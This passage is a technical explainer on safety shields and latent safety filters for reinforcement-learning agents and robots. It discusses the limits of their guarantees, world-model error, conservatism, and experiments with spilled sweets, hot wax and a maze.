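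The threshold is also too high for a guarantee over a whole episode. RECREG's main theorem requires the risk budgets of all steps to add up to the total risk that the designer accepts. A *Seaquest* episode can last 27,000 steps, and 27,000 budgets of 0.01 add up to 270, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the theorem no longer applies when the threshold is chosen freely. Dividing a total risk of 5% equally would allow about 0.0000019 per step. By the calculation above, the shield would then need to sample about 2.5 million futures before each action and find them all safe, or 8 million if the 1% chance of error had to cover all the checks in the episode.

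### Why more samples do not correct the model

The total error has two parts:

|estimate − real risk| ≤ |estimate − model's risk| + |model's risk − real risk|.

More samples reduce only the first part, the sampling error. Suppose an action has a 5% risk because a fast enemy sometimes appears from the left, but the world model was trained on data without this enemy. All the imagined futures are then safe. After a million of them, the model's risk is below 0.0005% with 99% confidence, but the real risk is still 5%.

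Each theorem needs a condition on the world model to limit the second part, the model error. Here n is the look-ahead, and the total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

| Method | Condition on the world model | Value at the published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Atari shield, April 2023 | The futures come from the true dynamics | No error allowed |
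| AMBS, general version, 2023 | Total variation at most ε/n in every state | Depends on ε and n |
| AMBS for Safety Gym, 2024 | KL divergence at most ε²/(2n²) in every state | 0.0000045 |
| RECREG, 2026 | Total variation at most ε/n for every state and action | 0.0002 to 0.0003 |

The error limit is divided by n because errors add up along the imagined future. But ε/n is twice as large as it should be. With ε = 0.09 and n = 30, it allows an error of 0.003 per step. If the real agent had a 0.003 chance of a violation at every step and the model predicted none, the real risk over 30 steps would be 1 − 0.997³⁰ ≈ 0.086. The model error alone would use almost all of ε, although half of ε is reserved for sampling error in the theorem. The 2024 condition avoids this problem by requiring a total variation of at most ε/(2n), which is 0.0015 here.

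Checking any of these conditions directly would require the true transition probabilities, which the method is designed to do without. For environments with few states, the designer can instead count how often the agent has tried each action. For some continuous systems, such as those with linear dynamics, theorems show how much data is enough. Neither approach applies to a large neural network trained on camera images.

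Goodall and Belardinelli call the condition quite strong and suggest that the model may need to be accurate only in the states that matter for safety. That would still be difficult, because these include dangerous states, for which the model has the least data.

Even an accurate model limits only part of the risk. The AMBS check estimates the risk of continuing with the task policy. If that risk is too high, the backup policy takes over, and Goodall and Belardinelli guarantee safety in that case only if the backup policy has finished learning. With images, their theorem also assumes that the latent state keeps all the information from past observations and actions that helps determine the current state.

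## What a learned latent state leaves out

A latent safety filter uses the same kind of world model as latent shielding, but it gives each latent state a number that shows whether the robot can still avoid failure from there, instead of counting violations in sampled futures. A neural network learns to recognize failure from recorded images that people have labeled as safe or failed, so failure isn't defined by a temporal-logic formula. Such filters have kept real robots from spilling sweets and overheating wax, but they can respond only to information in the latent state.

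### The safety recursion

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, took a method from control theory, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and applied it to latent states. It rests on the recursion

V(z) = min{l(z), max over a of V(f(z, a))},

which has these terms:

- z is the current latent state.
- f(z, a) is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a.
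- l(z) is the margin, a score that is negative if z is a failure and positive otherwise.
- V(z) is the lowest margin that will ever occur from z onwards if the robot acts as safely as possible.

The maximum corresponds to choosing the safest action. The minimum is set by the worst moment, so a robot that spills something and then wipes it up still has a negative value.

Suppose a robot holds an open bag of sweets, which can be level, tipped or spilled. From the level state, the robot can hold the bag still or yank it, which tips it. Once the bag has tipped, the sweets fall out whatever the robot does. The calculation starts with V = l and applies the recursion until nothing changes:

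| State | Margin l | Possible next states | V after one pass | V after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | Level or tipped | 2 | 2 |
| Tipped | 1 | Spilled | −1 | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | −1 | −1 |

The tipped bag has a positive margin because nothing has fallen out yet. Its value is min{1, −1} = −1 because every action leads to a spill. The level bag keeps the value min{2, max(2, −1)} = 2, since the robot can hold still forever.

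Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state and looks up its value. If the value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value. With the level bag, the filter permits holding still and blocks the yank.

### Compared with the winning region

The states with V ≥ 0 correspond to the winning region of a safety game, since both exclude every state from which failure is unavoidable. The game algorithm would also remove the tipped bag on its first pass. The difference lies in where the ingredients come from:

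| Ingredient | Safety game | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| States | Pairs of automaton states | Vectors produced by a trained encoder |
| Effects of actions | Every outcome the abstraction allows | Predictions of a world model |
| Failure | Violation of a formula | Output of a trained classifier |
| Solution | Exact elimination | Neural network trained by reinforcement learning |

If the world model's predictions are random, the recursion averages over them instead of taking the worst. An action that leads to a value of 2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4 then scores 0.8 and passes, even though it has a 40% chance of making failure unavoidable. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a designer could use the worst of several samples instead.

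An exact solution is out of reach because the latent state is too large (544 numbers in one of their simulations). They therefore train a network to approximate V, using a version with a discount factor γ:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{l(z), max over a of V(f(z, a))}.

The discount gives the equation a single solution, but it can also make a state count as safe when a distant failure is unavoidable. If the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure k steps ahead, and −1 from then on, then V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive from k = 69, so a robot that cannot avoid failing in 69 steps would count as safe. Even a perfect solution would be valid only for the world as the model represents it, and Nakamura and colleagues state that their practical version has no formal guarantee.

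### Cars, blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to steer around a round obstacle, a task where it is possible to compute exactly which states make a collision unavoidable. The filter received an overhead image and the car's heading. It correctly classified 97.6% of states as safe or unsafe, compared with 98.0% for a similar filter that was given the car's true position and dynamics. From 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the image-based filter prevented a collision in 240 cases and the other filter in 246.

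Training data without right turns made the filter too cautious. It classified states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could save the car.

In the next simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The comparison was with the arm's own policy, trained with a penalty for toppling, and with SQRL, a filter that estimates the risk of a violation and blocks actions above a threshold. Each ran from 50 random starting positions:

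| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

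The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. People labelled the spills. A policy that had learned to grab the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one Skittle fell. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

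The filter also worked with differently coloured Skittles bags and a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags but the world model mispredicted how they would move.

In a later test, the switching filter kept the sweets in the bag but also stopped the arm from lifting it, so the arm couldn't finish the task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, trace part of the problem to the yes-or-no labels. A classifier trained on them gives all safe states nearly the same margin, so the filter can't distinguish slightly risky actions from harmless ones until the last moment. They trained a margin that changes gradually and a filter that corrects the action as little as possible. On the real arm, the share of runs that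 finished the task safely rose from 38% to 80%.

A good failure classifier doesn't guarantee a good safety filter. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) built filters on several vision networks for a simulated humanoid robot that had to place an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl. Without a filter, the robot spent an average of 4.98 steps per episode in a failure state. One network, DINO, produced some of the best failure classifiers, but the filter fine-tuned on it reduced that average only to 4.62. A variant that condenses the same network's output into a shorter vector reduced it to 0.42.

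### Imagined safety in unfamiliar situations

A world model can also wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained one on images of a car that never entered a forbidden zone. When the model had to predict a drive into the zone, its prediction had the car jump to a safe place elsewhere, so a filter built on this model would permit the drive.

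To address this, they count unfamiliar transitions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state, and a transition counts as unfamiliar if the disagreement u between the predictions exceeds a threshold ε. The new margin is min{l(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant, so the recursion steers the robot away from both known failures and unfamiliar transitions.

The disagreement measure has to consider the action as well as the predicted state, because the car's predicted state looks familiar on its own. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a filter based on this measure recognised 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a filter based only on how familiar the latent state looked.

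In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the ordinary latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. It succeeded safely in 58%, 68% and 72% of runs, respectively. The uncertainty-aware filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and 8% of its runs ended without success or failure. On a real Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. It collapsed less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the ordinary one.

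Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε, but its guarantee limits only how often the filter flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar, not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues add that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

### Comparing predictions with the next image

Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone absent from the training data. The networks' disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and the uncertainty-aware filter let the car crash.

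Cao and Bansal instead wait for the next image and measure the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder produces. These recent errors set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then uses the lowest value V anywhere in the ball. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the ball expanded, and the filter steered the car away in time.

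They also tested a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying successful and failed throws in 480 runs. When they fed the world model images that were ten steps old, their filter still rescued many of the failed throws, and the best of the three other filters rescued half as many. In a simulated task with a vase, Seo and colleagues' uncertainty-aware filter had the fewest failures when the model was wrong in this way. But it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

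The filter becomes more conservative only after the model makes a visible error. The method's theorem is also loose. With the settings of the tomato test, the prediction error may exceed the radius in up to 62% of steps in a 100-step run (45% plus a margin of 17 percentage points for a run of that length), and this bound holds with a probability of at least 75%. The bound covers the size of the prediction errors, not the number of failures.

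### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

Some dangers produce no prediction error because they don't show up in the camera images. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. It did so in all 20 trials with colour and infrared images, but with colour images alone it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20.

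Ordinary accuracy would have made it hard to notice how poorly the colour images distinguished overheated wax from safe wax. A simple classifier labelled 87% of them correctly, but mainly because most showed safe wax. When both classes counted equally, its accuracy was 63%. Colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty about the label, while infrared images removed about 80%.

Training on infrared data can help even if the deployed robot has no infrared camera. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting helps, but not how hot the wax was, so it still could not determine when to lift. It acted at about 67 °C on average, with wide variation, compared with 71 °C for the filter that received infrared images.

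The other test used an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A colour camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether the bottle is full. For more than half of the movements that went on to spill rice, the model using only the camera predicted a spill probability below 20%. A model that also received data from a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once.

Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold, aiming to let through about 12% of spills:

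| Sensors | Poured from the full bottle | Poured from the empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Each filter was tested in 50 trials per bottle, and both came close to the target. But the camera-only filter had to stop nearly all pouring because it could not tell the harmless bottle from the dangerous one.

### One vector for two situations

The bottle test shows how many of these failures happen. If the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe situation to the same vector, any filter that uses only that vector must treat a given action the same way in both. It either permits the action in both, which is dangerous, or blocks it in both, which is needlessly cautious. A better classifier, a longer look-ahead or a recalibrated threshold can only change which error the filter makes.

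Either the sensor or the encoder can merge different situations into one latent state. *Towards Safe World Models*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes situations that produce the same sensor input from cases where the encoder discards a hazard visible in the input. A world model can reconstruct most of an image well and still omit a small hazard. According to the survey, not every visual ambiguity affects safety.

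Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, proved that the merging can be undetectable. In their example, a system is described by two numbers, and the encoder keeps only the first. The second number never affects the first, but the system becomes unsafe when the second gets too large. If the second number starts at exactly zero, it stays there and the system is safe forever. If it starts slightly above zero, it grows exponentially and the system eventually fails. The latent states and actions are identical in both runs, so no program that receives only these can tell the runs apart. The world model predicts the latent state perfectly, so the error that Cao and Bansal measure would stay at zero.

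If the hidden quantity stays within limits, the filter can do better by keeping two safety margins, one for the world model's errors and one for the largest difference in safety between situations that share a vector. If wax at 67 °C can look the same as wax at 72 °C but larger differences always show, the filter can treat 67 °C as the limit. In tests with learned encoders for a pole balanced on a cart, the encoders that gave a useful bound could be identified from the second margin but not from the model's error.

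### Measuring the forced caution

Computing that margin requires the true state, which a robot's logs rarely contain. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) instead uses recorded actions, each labelled safe or hazardous by its outcome. It groups similar latent states and actions into cells, then measures the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

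Suppose one cell holds 40 safe actions and no hazards, another holds 50 safe actions and one hazard, and a third holds 10 safe actions and 20 hazards. The overlap is (50 + 10) / 100 = 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block the second and third cells to stop every recorded hazard, so it blocks at least 60% of the safe actions. A real filter can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap is useful for comparing latent states but doesn't predict how often a filter will block actions.

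Mootz and colleagues used it to compare three places where a designer can add the safety labels. In the first, the world model trains without the labels, and a classifier later learns to predict them from the world model's latent state. In the second, the labels are part of the world model's own training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate, smaller encoder on the labels.

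The test took place in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. A block, visible only in the camera image, stood in a random place. Each filter was calibrated with conformal prediction to accept about 2% of hazards. The experiment also used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

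| Measure | Classifier on the world model | Labels in the world model's training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards caused by the block and accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The camera images showed the block clearly, but the ordinary world model's latent state contained almost no information about it. The model's filter made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 and accepting it in 116. The filter still met the 2% target on average, despite a 15% miss rate for the block, because most hazards came from the walls.

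Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 48% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting something. With the separate encoder's filter, 7% did, slightly more than with the other two filters, which often stopped the ball altogether.

The refusal figures depend on the classifiers as well as the latent states. The same type of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the full true state, more than it did with the separate encoder. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model, so it is unclear how well the ranking generalizes. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model drops, but not information missing from the sensor data, such as the contents of an opaque bottle.

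### Working without a formula

Dropping the formula makes it possible to guard against hazards that are hard to describe in symbols. A formula about spilling needs a definition of "spilled", and a shield also needs an abstraction of how a soft bag, loose sweets and a gripper move together. Pictures of spilled sweets are easy to label, but Nakamura and colleagues consider both the definition and the abstraction extremely difficult to write down, even for someone who knows the exact position of every object.

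This limitation matters most for rules about order and time, because the failure classifier scores one latent state at a time. To enforce "keep the valve open for three seconds", the latent state would have to record how long the valve has been open, and someone would have to label the violations. RECREG's 30-step rule in *Seaquest* shows this is possible, but an automaton built from a formula supplied its labels. The robot tests above used only failures visible in a single camera or infrared image.

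The specification also becomes unreadable. An engineer can read G(level < 100) and see that it permits 99.9 litres. In the rice test, a failure meant more than five spilled grains, but the filter uses whatever boundary its classifier learned from the labelled images. Engineers can check that boundary only by testing it on more images.

Changing the rule normally means training a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the user supply a picture of an unwanted outcome while the robot is in use. The filter treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to the picture's latent state exceeds a calibrated threshold. In a sweeping task, for example, the user could forbid pushing objects into one area of a table and later switch to another area. However, a picture can't specify that one event must come before another.

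Temporal-logic rules can sometimes be checked in a learned latent space. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian cite work that does this using a finite abstraction of the learned latent dynamics. The method restricts the encoder to convex functions so that the regions named in the rule keep their meaning in the latent space. It therefore doesn't help with an encoder that is already trained.
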